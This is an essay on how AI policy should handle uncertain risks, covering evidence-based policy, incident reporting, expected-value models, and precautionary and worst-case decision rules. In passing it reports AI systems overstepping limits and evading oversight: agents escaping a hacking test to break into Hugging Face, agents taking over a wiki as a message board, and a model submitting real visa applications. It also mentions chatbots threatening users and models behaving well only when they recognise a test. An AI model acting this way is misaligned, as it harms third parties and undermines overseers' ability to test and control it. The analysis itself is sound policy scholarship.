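*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) agrees that policy needs evidence. It objects that a strict demand for evidence favours the risks people happen to have studied, which depend on who is allowed to investigate and who funds the research. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause, so outside researchers could not learn from it.

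Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Developers can spot openly prejudiced statements and train a model not to make them, but subtler biases in how the model associates people with ideas remain. A government that acts only on strong evidence will therefore tend to deal with open prejudice and neglect the subtler biases.

Companies have a reason not to write down the safety problems they find. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns engineers against raising safety concerns by email, because an opposing lawyer may show the email to a jury. Ford lost *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), a case about the Pinto's fuel tank, partly because of such internal documents. Unless companies are required to keep these records, those that check for safety problems may look worse in court than those that never did.

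### Tobacco and oil

Casper and colleagues also argue that industries have used the demand for evidence to delay regulation. They draw on *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), in which the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how business interests resisted action on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. In each case, these groups said it was too early to act and promoted research that cast doubt on the danger.

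Casper and colleagues show how familiar this argument is by printing three quotations and asking the reader to guess which are about AI. The first is from a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should do nothing about tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". The second is from Fred Singer, who wrote in 1990 that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic action. The third is from members of Congress who opposed SB 1047 in 2024. Casper and colleagues also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco. He had helped the company delay regulation but later called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay".

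They add that five of the 17 people who wrote the 2024 statement had company ties that it didn't disclose. One was a vice president of AI research at Meta. In October 2024, the authors added a note admitting that some of them had other affiliations, but they didn't say which.

The similar wording proves little, because an honest sceptic would use the same words as a dishonest one. The tobacco and oil companies behaved badly because they played down existing evidence. The US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964, a year before the doctor testified, that smoking causes lung cancer. Fossil-fuel companies misled the public about climate change although their own reports contained forecasts of severe harm. No comparable proof of a coming AI catastrophe has emerged from the files of an AI company, and the heads of several AI companies have publicly warned of one.

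But AI companies have private evidence of smaller failures. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI apparently knew about this for months before it became public. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), a model that Anthropic was testing submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a real State Department website in May and August 2026. Anthropic itself reported this to the government and made it public in October.

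These failures are much less serious than hiding a death toll, but they support the analogy's point about access, since outsiders can't weigh evidence that only the companies have seen. That is a good argument for compulsory disclosure, but it doesn't show that people who ask for evidence are acting in bad faith. Governments have also overreacted, as they did in the encryption case.

### Rules that produce evidence

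Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because process rules will reduce it.

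Casper and colleagues propose 15 regulatory goals that would help produce evidence about AI risks. Governments could require developers to register powerful models, publish risk assessments by their own staff and by independent testers, document how they would shut a system down, and report serious incidents. They could also protect whistleblowers and let courts compare developers' safety records, which would make it risky to keep poor records. When Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025, only Brazil and the European Union required incident reports, and none allowed the comparison in court. Britain and the United States each had a government institute for AI safety, which is one of the 15 goals, but had fully adopted none of the others.

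Developers may complain about the burden, but Casper and colleagues reply that the largest companies have already promised to do the most demanding things on the list. To those who fear that disclosure will lead to restrictions, they answer that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded lawmakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. Narayanan and Kapoor have their own reason to agree, since they say a government owes its citizens justification, and better evidence could allow it to provide that.

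The line between the two kinds of rule is not always clear. Requiring developers to publish the results of a safety test is a process rule, but requiring them to pass the test before release can keep a product off the market for years. The case for acting early is therefore strongest for rules that only require developers to test their systems and report what they find.

The two sides now largely agree on these rules. In July 2025, the 17 people who wrote the 2024 statement and three others published an article in *Science*. It cites Casper and colleagues, acknowledges the tobacco and fossil-fuel precedents, and lists its authors' company ties. In Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, the lead author, Rishi Bommasani, says the aim is for policy to speed up the production of evidence and so "avoid being paralyzed" by the lack of it. Bommasani and his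 co-authors want governments to encourage testing before release, require major companies to publish more about their safety practices, monitor harms after release, and protect independent researchers from bans and lawsuits. Narayanan, one of the co-authors, wrote with Kapoor in 2026 that people on both sides of the wider debate accept transparency rules, audits and protections for researchers.

The article no longer contains the sentence about highly committal policy, but the disagreement behind it remains. The article lists AI-assisted biological attacks and loss of control among the risks with only partial evidence. It recommends gathering more evidence on these risks but doesn't say whether governments should restrict anything in the meantime.

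### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's SB 53 already required developers to report certain incidents, but according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, state officials said this one fell below the law's threshold. OpenAI notified the European Union, but the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation. The public learned about this and similar incidents from independent researchers and from companies and government testers that chose to publish. So a rule meant to produce evidence can miss the most useful evidence if lawmakers set the reporting threshold badly.

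Both camps have since concentrated on fixing such rules. Scott Singer and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the Science article, helped to write *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on implementing SB 53. Matias and Zhang want independent incident reporting to cover more than the most advanced models, because ordinary agents are already in wide use. Hoefer reports that in October a White House task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, although the practices that federal agencies published that month are voluntary. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Rob Wiblin sees signs that the Congress elected in November might pass mandatory reporting with enough votes to override a veto.

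People disagree about what the incident implies for the larger risk. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* says that it and similar incidents confirm arguments that were once theoretical, but concedes that they have done no significant damage. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, disputes this in AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*. She says that basic engineering practices would have prevented the break-in, and that talk of agents with intentions lets OpenAI avoid responsibility. The political scientist Rob Reich said at a Stanford discussion, described in Stanford HAI's *Can AI Be Slowed Down*, that he was most worried by the agents' apparent deception combined with the lack of a mature science to explain it. Khlaaf could be right about the cause and Reich about the danger, since a company that neglects basic precautions with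 today's agents may neglect them with more capable ones.

### Evidence of a harm that happens once

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late. Smoking killed millions of people, but the early deaths gave doctors the statistics to warn later smokers. If people permanently lost control of an AI system, there would be no later cases to prevent, so the evidence would have to come from something other than the harm itself.

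A good record is weak evidence of safety. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. A vehicle with a one-in-ten chance of failing on each flight has a 39% chance of surviving nine flights. The engineers' warnings about the seals on the booster rockets were more informative than the nine successes, but managers launched anyway.

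Near misses and other precursors can serve as warnings for AI if people agree beforehand on what they would mean. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* assesses the 2026 incidents on a scale of warning levels from normal operation to a fundamental loss of control. In 2024, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a blueprint for matching possible developments, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm, to policy responses. People who disagree about how likely a development is could still agree on what to do if it happens. If they had agreed in 2025 that a break-in by escaped agents would lead to an independent investigation, the investigation could have begun without a debate over whether the agents had gone rogue.

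Governments roughly followed this approach with the ozone layer, taking a cheap measure early and an expensive one after the evidence improved. In 1974, two chemists predicted that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the layer. The United States banned them from most spray cans in 1978, before anyone had detected the damage. In 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed to much larger cuts.

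This worked because the ozone layer thinned gradually enough for people to measure the damage and still repair it. AI systems might likewise fail in small ways for years before any of them could do lasting harm, or the first failure serious enough to convince the sceptics might be a catastrophe. Anyone who proposes to wait for demonstrated evidence is forecasting that the small failures will come first, and nobody has demonstrated evidence for that forecast.

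## The view that a probability is enough

On the expected-value view, a decision-maker can act without knowledge or demonstrated harm if she has estimates of how probable each outcome is and how good or bad it would be. She multiplies the two for each outcome, adds up the results for each option, and picks the option with the highest total. If the only choice is whether to take a particular precaution, this amounts to the threshold formula.

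The best argument for this view is that nobody can avoid relying on a probability. Suppose a safeguard for a coding agent is worth its cost once the chance of disaster exceeds 0.5%. A company that releases the agent without the safeguard is acting as though the chance were no higher than that, even if its managers insist that the chance is unknowable. Defenders of expected value would rather the managers wrote down a number, so that others could criticise it.

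### Cowen and Alexander on radical uncertainty

The economist Tyler Cowen argued against relying on such numbers in the Marginal Revolution blog post *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). He writes that when people began using printing and fossil fuels, nobody had any real idea what they would change, and he thinks AI is equally unpredictable beyond the short term. He therefore favours "radical agnosticism" and considers every specific scenario, including human extinction, fairly unlikely. He adds that people who argue about the future for long enough tend to become pessimists, because it is easier to describe how everything could be destroyed than how it might hold together.

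Cowen expects critics to ask whether he would board a plane without knowing if it could land. He answers that staying on the ground isn't an option. Most living Americans grew up in a long period of American dominance and slow technological change, and he thinks that period is ending with or without AI. A country that rejected AI would still face an unpredictable future, without AI's benefits, and China might develop the technology instead. So he thinks we should "take the plunge", though he supports research on making AI safe and has funded some of it.

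The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to conclude that a situation will be fine because we can't predict anything about it. If astronomers saw a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, nobody could say what would happen next, but that uncertainty shouldn't reassure us.

Alexander tries three ways of repairing Cowen's argument and rejects them all. The first is to argue that humanity has survived about a hundred major inventions, so another is unlikely to kill everyone. But one could also argue that whenever a more intelligent human species appeared, it wiped out the one before, and somebody would have to explain why the first comparison is better. The second is to argue that extinction is one of a hundred possible outcomes and so has a 1% chance, but the count depends on how finely one divides the outcomes.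 The third is to treat any unproven danger as having no chance of happening. Alexander compares this to doctors who said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus could spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

Alexander is right that Cowen's agnosticism doesn't make disaster improbable. If there are a hundred detailed scenarios with a 1% chance each, and 30 of them end in disaster, the chance of disaster is 30%. But Alexander's own rule of assigning a 50% probability under total uncertainty has a similar flaw. It would give 50% each to the claims that the aliens are hostile, that they are traders and that the ship is empty, and these probabilities can't all be right. His estimate of a 33% chance that AI will cause human extinction doesn't come from this rule but, he says, from thinking about the question at length.

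Cowen's stronger point is that a decision depends on the difference between the options. If stopping AI would leave people exposed to another catastrophe that AI could have prevented, that risk should count too. Alexander hardly addresses this. But Cowen needs forecasts to make the comparison. He predicts that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad, that AI can help with other existential risks, and that countries won't cooperate to control it. If nobody can foresee even the medium-term effects of AI, it is hard to see how he can rely on these predictions. He also says little about the middle option of going ahead more slowly.

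### When the probability is itself uncertain

Suppose an insurer takes on 1,000 new drivers. Half have a 1% chance of crashing this year and half have a 29% chance, but the insurer can't tell which are which. It should expect about 150 crashes, so it should charge each driver as though the chance were 15%, even though no driver's chance is 15%. Likewise, someone making a single, final choice about an AI system should treat an even chance of a 1% or a 29% risk as a 15% risk.

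Alex Bates disputes this use of averages in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay he entered in a forecasting competition. In a model by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, AI permanently disempowers humanity only if six steps all happen. Bates adapted the model to estimate the risk once someone has invented artificial general intelligence. He asked 42 people how likely each step was if the previous ones had happened. The product of their average answers was 18.7%.

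Bates next made 5,000 artificial forecasts. For each, he picked a random respondent's answer to each of the six questions and multiplied the answers together. About half of the forecasts were below 3%, and about 5% were at 50% or higher. He gives 1.6% as his best single estimate and says "means are misleading".

Bates explains that one low answer makes the whole product low, and a high answer can't make up for it. Four steps at 60% followed by one at 10% give about 1%, and adding a sixth step at 100% would leave it at 1%. This is why so many of his forecasts are low, but it doesn't reduce their average. When the answers are drawn independently, the average of the products should be about the same as the product of the averages. Bates says the simple average is perhaps around 15%.

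He gets 1.6% by using the geometric mean instead, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. The geometric mean of 1% and 29% is 5.4%, so an insurer that used it to set premiums would budget for 54 crashes and have to pay for about 150. If half the drivers had no chance of crashing, the geometric mean would be zero, whatever the risk for the other half.

Bates borrowed his method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why we see no sign of aliens. He explains their idea with an example from Alexander, in which God tosses a coin and creates ten billion alien civilisations if it lands heads and none if tails. The average number of civilisations is five billion, but an empty sky would not be surprising. The average is misleading here because it is a number of civilisations, and the question is how likely any are to exist. Bates is averaging probabilities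 of catastrophe, so the simple average already gives the probability of a catastrophe.

The spread does matter when people can learn more before they choose, as it did with the coding agent's poorly supported 0.6% estimate. Bates therefore has a stronger case when he recommends more research on whether the risk is high or low. If it turned out to be low, he says, people might avoid spending trillions of dollars on unnecessary safeguards. He thinks the most useful question is whether people could contain an AI that tried to take over. His respondents put the chance that they would fail to contain it at 57% on average, while the 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert put it at 76%.

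Bates acknowledges that his method is very sensitive to connections between the steps. Suppose each of two steps has either a 10% or a 90% chance of happening, and both possibilities are equally likely. If the steps are unrelated, the average chance that both happen is 25%. If they always have the same chance, it is 41%. By mixing different people's answers at random, Bates treats the steps as unrelated. He also notes that his figures describe the opinions of people interested in AI risk, who may be wrong.

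### Waiting for a test

A developer can usually test a system before deciding whether to launch it. Suppose a launch is worth 10 units, but there is a 5% chance that the system has a fault that would do 100 units of harm. The expected value of launching immediately is 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 5 units.

A test would delay the launch, a loss of 1 unit. It catches 80% of faults and gives no false alarms, and the developer will cancel the launch if it finds a fault. There is a 4% chance that the test finds a fault, so the chance of launching is 96%. There is a 1% chance that the test misses a fault and the developer launches a faulty system. The expected value of testing first is 0.96 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 − 1, which is 7.6.

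Testing is therefore better by 2.6 units, even though the system is probably sound and the test is imperfect. With the other figures unchanged, testing would be worthwhile if it caught more than about 22% of faults. If the test caught 80% of faults but wrongly failed a tenth of sound systems, the value of testing first would fall to 6.65, which is still more than 5. With the original test, launching at once would be better if the delay reduced the value by more than 3.6 units.

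The earlier threshold formula needs only one change here, because each fault the test catches saves the loss L but gives up the value of the launch, V. If C is the cost of the test and r is the fraction of faults it catches, testing first is better than launching at once when

p > C/(r(L − V))

For this system, the threshold is about 1.4%.

| Probability of a fault | Value of launching at once | Value of testing first | Best choice |
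|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 8.7 | Launch |
| 5% | 5 | 7.6 | Test |
| 30% | −20 | 0.6 | Test |
| 40% | −30 | −2.2 | Cancel |

As with the safeguard, estimates as far apart as 5% and 30% lead to the same choice. But the test has to be informative. If a model can recognise a test and behave well only then, the test might catch too few faults to justify the delay. Passing it would also do little to lower the estimated chance of a fault.

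### How much to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) applies expected value to the whole economy. US government agencies value an average American life at about $10 million when they choose safety policies. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head.

Jones doesn't conclude that people should spend all of that, because the money might not buy much safety. In his basic case, he assumes a one-time 1% risk of extinction in ten years. No amount of spending can remove more than half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. He finds it best to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which would reduce the risk to 0.67%. This calculation counts only people alive now.

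The best amount to spend depends heavily on how well the spending works, which nobody has measured. If the spending were one-fifth as effective as assumed, the best amount would be zero. So people who agree about the probability of disaster can reasonably disagree about how much to spend.

Jones also ran the calculation 10 million times with values drawn at random, including a risk between 0% and 2%. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs. Each run calculates the best budget for someone who knows how large the risk is and how well spending works. A government has to set one budget without knowing either, and the average across runs isn't necessarily its best choice.

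Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reach a similarly large figure in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). They find that even with risks of about 1%, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid an AI catastrophe, and they conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. But their calculation gives the most that people should pay to remove the risk completely, and it doesn't show that spending this much would remove it.

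In a set of slides, Jones (2025) considers whether to develop AI that would greatly speed up economic growth but might kill everyone. People who get the same benefit from every doubling of their income should accept a 33% risk. If extra income loses its value faster than that, the acceptable risk falls to 2% or less, because people who are already rich gain more from extra years of life than from another television. But if AI also halved death rates, for example by curing cancer, these more cautious people should accept a risk of about 25%.

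### How fast to go

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might turn out to be disastrous. In their main example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster will happen at some point, after 20 years on average. If it does, half of the industries that have adopted the technology can't stop using it, and they suffer damage worth one to five times their output. The longer nothing goes wrong, the less likely a disaster becomes. Under their rule for updating beliefs, 20 years without a disaster would reduce the 20% to about 8%, and 40 years to about 3%.

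Acemoglu and Lensman find that an industry should adopt a new technology once this year's gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it if disaster strikes. In their example, the old technology grows by 2% a year. Full adoption of the new one takes about 40 years if it grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%, because a more powerful technology would also do more damage. The planner in their model goes slowly, even though she isn't averse to risk, because some mistakes are irreversible and waiting gives her more information.

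They also find that private firms adopt the technology too quickly if they bear only part of the damage. A government could tax use of the technology or make the most dangerous industries wait to adopt it.

Some of the delay comes from Acemoglu and Lensman's assumptions. The new technology starts out no better than the old one, so society loses little by waiting at first. Even after ten years, it is only about 6% better in the slower-growing case and 20% better in the faster one. Society also learns about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. If hospitals can discover a coding agent's faults only by using it, they would learn very little during a general delay, and letting a few of them try it on unimportant files would be better. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might help people learn, although it might also increase the danger.

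In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) applies similar reasoning to a leading AI company. The company divides its computing power between customers, more capable models and safety research. A regulator wants to keep the monthly risk of losing control of AI below roughly 1%, without delaying any advance by more than a year. The regulator must set the rules before knowing how productive safety research will be.

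Gan takes many of his inputs from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In its example, the risk is 75% if development continues at full speed for 18 months. To keep the risk under the cap, the company must halve the danger from its final model almost six times. At the productivity Gan infers from the group's judgements, each halving would take 2.9 months if the company did nothing else, or about 17 months in all. The company has 30 months, but it must also spend some of its computing power on development. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan infers, no plan could keep both promises.

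In one plan, the company does only safety research at first, then develops its models at the original speed. This development takes a smaller share of its computing power than before because the total has grown. If safety research is only just productive enough for this plan, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. If research is as productive as Gan infers, they lose 4.1% under the cheapest plan of this kind. Better evidence about safety research could therefore save customers a lot. But the inputs are judgements, so the 8% is much less certain than the conclusion that the two promises may conflict.

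Gan's regulator also doesn't use simple expected value. She wants both promises to hold at every level of productivity she can't rule out, so she plans for the lowest of those levels rather than the average.

### Pascal's wager

In the 17th century, Blaise Pascal argued that people should live as though God exists, because even a small chance of infinite happiness is worth any finite sacrifice. Critics say expected-value arguments about AI work the same way, because even a tiny probability of a bad enough disaster seems to justify any precaution, however expensive.

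The usual reply is that the probabilities in dispute aren't minuscule. Alexander estimates 33%, Bates 1.6%, and Jones's basic case uses 1%. Even 1.6% is high by everyday standards. Bates says he would think very hard about donating bone marrow to save a stranger if the operation had that chance of killing him. The losses don't have to be infinite either. Jones gives no weight to future generations, and he finds that if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the best amount to spend would be zero, a result Pascal's argument would never produce.

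This reply works only if the percentages are roughly right. It also doesn't help people who justify a precaution by counting trillions of possible future lives. At those stakes, the probability needed to justify acting can be so low that nobody could tell whether the actual probability is above it, or even whether the precaution does more good than harm. Critics of Pascal's wager point out that a different god might punish people for believing in Pascal's. Similarly, a ban on AI might have a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction and a one-in-a-billion chance of causing it, by delaying a defence against something else.

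The objection can also apply when the risk is large but the precaution barely reduces it. Suppose there is a 5% chance that AI will kill all eight billion people, and a rule would remove a millionth of that risk. The rule would save 400 lives on average, which would easily justify a modest burden. A precaution can be worth taking even if its effect is small. Wearing a seat belt on a single journey barely changes the chance of dying, but we know from crash statistics that it helps. If the millionth is only a guess, and the rule could just as easily increase the risk, the estimate of 400 lives saved is no reason to adopt it.

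The reply also can't help someone who says only that a disaster can't be ruled out, because they haven't given a probability, such as 1% or 33%, to multiply by the loss.

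## The view that a credible possibility of disaster is enough

People who think a disaster is possible but can't say how probable it is can decide what to do in two main ways. They can take precautions against any credible threat of serious harm, as supporters of the precautionary principle recommend, or they can look for a policy that turns out tolerably well whether or not the threat is real. Either way, they think a government that lacks a probability should still be willing to act, without inventing one to calculate the expected harm.

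### The precautionary principle

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, compare today's warnings about AI with a speech on climate change that Vanuatu's ambassador to the United Nations gave in 1991, when scientists were less sure that people were causing it. He explained why small island states wouldn't wait for conclusive evidence: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." In 1992, governments agreed to the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which contains the best-known wording of the precautionary principle. It says that governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to delay cost-effective measures to protect the environment.

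This wording excludes only one excuse for delay, the lack of proof. An official can still oppose a measure because it costs too much or because the threat isn't serious. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, calls this the weak form of the principle. In the strong form, people who can't rule out serious harm must take serious measures to prevent it. Suppose a regulator suspects that a coding agent could wipe out patients' records. Under the weak form, she can't put off requiring backups just because nobody has proved that this will happen, while the strong form requires her to act unless someone shows that it won't.

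Some versions also reverse the burden of proof, so that anyone who wants to do something risky must first show that it is safe. Under a 1992 treaty on the north-east Atlantic, countries that wanted to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive wastes at sea had to report studies showing that this wouldn't harm people or marine life. Druzin and colleagues want a similar rule for AI, under which no one could put an AI product on the market until its potential adverse effects, including any threat to human existence, are "fully understood". They argue that whoever creates a danger usually has most of the information about it. Taken literally, though, that standard would keep almost everything off the market, including new drugs, whose effects nobody fully understands.

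Druzin and colleagues admit that this reversal of the burden of proof doesn't yet have enough international support. In 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills, the International Court of Justice said that a precautionary approach might help to interpret the two countries' treaty but didn't therefore reverse the burden of proof.

Some argue that states already have a legal duty to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, even though scientists disagree about whether the risk exists. They rely partly on a 2011 opinion about seabed mining, in which an international tribunal found that states must take care wherever there are "plausible indications of potential risks". It isn't certain that this duty extends to AI. In 1998, appeal judges at the World Trade Organization (WTO) said that the precautionary principle still had no authoritative formulation outside environmental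 law.

The principle has stronger support as a permission to act than as a requirement. In a 2001 case about asbestos, WTO judges ruled that governments may base health rules on a minority scientific opinion if it comes from qualified and respected sources. A country that restricted an AI model could use the same argument against a trade complaint, even if most experts thought the model was safe.

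### Choosing by the worst case

The precautionary principle gives little guidance about how far a precaution should go. *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Tokson, 2024), a law professor's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay on extinction probabilities, offers a more definite rule. Tokson thinks policymakers who face an uncertain but nontrivial risk of catastrophe can use maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

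People who used maximin for everything would never cross a road to buy milk, because being run over is worse than having no milk. In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore follows Rawls in recommending it only to people who have no reliable probabilities, who care little about gaining more than the cautious option guarantees, and who couldn't accept the worst outcomes of the other options. He adds that those outcomes must be realistic. A diner with a severe peanut allergy may meet all these conditions. The waiter doesn't know whether the sauce contains peanuts, restaurants often use them, and another dish is nearly as good. The diner should order the other dish without estimating a probability.

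AI policy fits Gardiner's conditions less well. Extinction is clearly unacceptable, but people may care a great deal about what they would give up to avoid the risk. Someone with an incurable disease that AI might help to cure has no alternative that is nearly as good.

It is also unclear whether the policymakers Tokson describes lack probabilities. He cites a survey in which, he says, most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. If policymakers trust that figure, they can use expected value, which will already justify expensive precautions because so much is at stake. If they don't trust it, Tokson needs some other reason to call the risk substantial. He also accepts that regulation might be unjustified if policymakers estimate that the benefits it prevents outweigh the harms, a comparison that someone who looked only at worst outcomes would never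 make.

*There is no core to precaution* (2009), a reply to Gardiner, questions whether any single rule can describe what careful people do, and takes its examples from navigation. A ship's crew might keep a lookout, slow down in fog and carry lifeboats. None of these precautions is a stronger version of another, and the crew doesn't need maximin to see why they are sensible.

### The risks of precaution

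The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the most influential objection to the strong form in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that every option carries some risk, so the principle threatens to paralyse anyone who follows it, "forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between". A regulator who holds back a new drug until she is sure it is safe protects patients from side effects, but others may die waiting for it. A ban on advanced AI might likewise prevent a loss of control but delay a vaccine or leave a country exposed to hackers in countries without a ban.

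The philosopher Daniel Steel replies that a precaution should be proportionate to the threat, which he takes to require consistency and efficiency. Consistency rules out recommending a precaution if the evidence that it would do comparable harm is as strong as the evidence for the threat. Efficiency means choosing the least harmful of the precautions that pass this test.

Suppose engineers describe a plausible way in which faulty coding agents could shut down hospitals across a country. Switching off every agent overnight might plausibly shut down the same hospitals, if the hospitals have come to depend on them, so that precaution fails the consistency test. Requiring backups and a person's approval for large deletions would slow down some work, but nobody can describe how this could plausibly close a hospital. On Steel's account, precaution is paralysing only when every remedy is about as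 dangerous as the threat.

His test is harder to apply to a national ban on advanced AI. Someone who thinks that falling behind a hostile power could plausibly lead to catastrophe will say that the ban fails the test. An opponent will say that this danger is much less plausible than the danger from AI. They would then have to compare the evidence for the two dangers, which is close to comparing probabilities.

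Druzin and colleagues point out that Sunstein himself makes an exception for catastrophes. Under his Anti-Catastrophe Principle, he accepts a large margin of safety when people face a potentially catastrophic risk to which they can't assign probabilities, as long as regulators use the least costly means of reaching their goal. Regulators must still decide how much safety to aim for, because removing nearly all of a risk may cost far more than removing half of it, even by the cheapest means.

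### What counts as credible

These rules work only if people can tell credible threats from far-fetched ones. If a bare possibility of catastrophe were enough to require precautions, people would also have to guard against the bare possibility that the precautions would cause one.

McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, finds this problem in a different debate, about whether AI systems might be able to suffer. The philosopher Jonathan Birch recommends precautions once the chance of sentience would be "irresponsible to ignore", and McClelland notes that the precautions must be fairly undemanding. But McClelland argues that estimates of that chance have such a large margin of error that we often can't tell whether a system is above the threshold. Others would avoid the problem by not building any AI that might be conscious. McClelland replies that people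 can't agree on which systems those are either, because some confidently rule out consciousness in current language models and others don't.

People disagree in much the same way about whether AI disasters are credible. Tokson thinks that experts' warnings make the threat credible. The Chamber of Progress, an industry group that opposed SB 1047, dismissed such threats as "nightmare scenarios for which there is no basis in reality". Both could accept the Rio Declaration and still disagree about whether to regulate.

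Uncertainty about a threshold can also stop people from cooperating. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites experiments in which players could avert a shared loss by putting enough money into a common fund. When they didn't know how much was enough, contributions collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes. Each expected the others to hold back. Governments that don't know how capable an AI system must be before it becomes dangerous may wait for each other in the same way.

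McClelland's solution is to ask whether a system has states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious, which is easier to answer than whether it is conscious. If it has none, it can't suffer. A similar approach might work for disasters. Even if nobody can say how likely a coding agent is to escape its developer's control, testers can check whether it can copy itself to an outside computer. If it can't, that route to disaster is less credible for now, unless the agent hid the ability during the test.

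It also helps to increase precautions gradually as a threat becomes more credible. A law could require companies to run basic tests for a remote threat and meet stricter conditions for a more credible one. Small disagreements about credibility would then matter less than under a law that does nothing below some threshold and imposes a ban above it, where they could decide whether there is a ban.

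### One table and three decision rules

Suppose a government is considering two laws on AI agents. A strict law would keep the most capable agents out of hospitals and power grids. A staged law would begin with tests and reporting, and add restrictions if the tests revealed a danger. The government considers two possibilities, that advanced agents prove benign and that they prove dangerous. The table gives invented losses for each law in each case, counting both the losses caused by the law itself and the harm that AI does.

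| Option | Loss if AI proves benign | Loss if AI proves dangerous | Worst loss | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No law | 0 | 100 | 100 | 70 |
| Strict law | 10 | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| Staged law | 4 | 36 | 36 | 6 |

An official who uses maximin compares the worst losses and chooses the strict law, because 30 is the smallest.

Another official wants to avoid having chosen badly. Her regret in each future is the loss from her choice minus the smallest loss she could have had in that future. If AI proves dangerous, the smallest possible loss is 30, so she would regret the staged law by 6 and having no law by 70. If AI proves benign, the smallest loss is 0, so she would regret the staged law by 4 and the strict law by 10. Under the minimax regret rule, she chooses the staged law because its greatest regret is the smallest of the three.

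A third official uses expected value. If p is the probability that AI proves dangerous, his expected loss is 100p with no law, 10 + 20p with the strict law and 4 + 32p with the staged law. The staged law has the lowest expected loss when p is between about 6% and 50%. Below that range he would choose no law, and above it the strict one.

If all three officials put the danger at 3%, they will make three different choices. But two officials who use expected value will agree on the staged law even if one puts the danger at 10% and the other at 40%. The decision rule can therefore matter as much as the forecast.

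Each of the two rules that avoid probabilities has a weakness. Maximin ignores everything except the worst outcome, so the official who uses it would still choose the strict law if its cost in a benign future rose from 10 to 29.

His choice also depends on which futures he considers credible. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists what could go wrong with a proposed treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence. If countries refuse to sign, the result could be extinction. If they sign, they may lose the economic, scientific and medical benefits of AI, and fall behind any country that stays out or cheats. Suppose the official adds a future in which a rival country builds the dangerous system anyway, and the loss is 100 plus the cost of whichever law he has passed. The worst loss is now 110 with the strict law, 104 with the staged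 law and 100 with no law. Under maximin, adding this future reverses his decision and he should pass no law, although he hasn't said how probable that future is.

Adding an option to the list can change which one minimax regret selects. Suppose someone proposes a complete ban, with a loss of 50 if AI proves benign and 5 if it proves dangerous. The smallest possible loss in the dangerous future falls from 30 to 5, so the greatest regret is now 25 for the strict law, 31 for the staged law and 50 for the ban. The official switches from the staged law to the strict one because of a ban she doesn't want. A lobbyist who understood this could change her decision by adding an extreme proposal.

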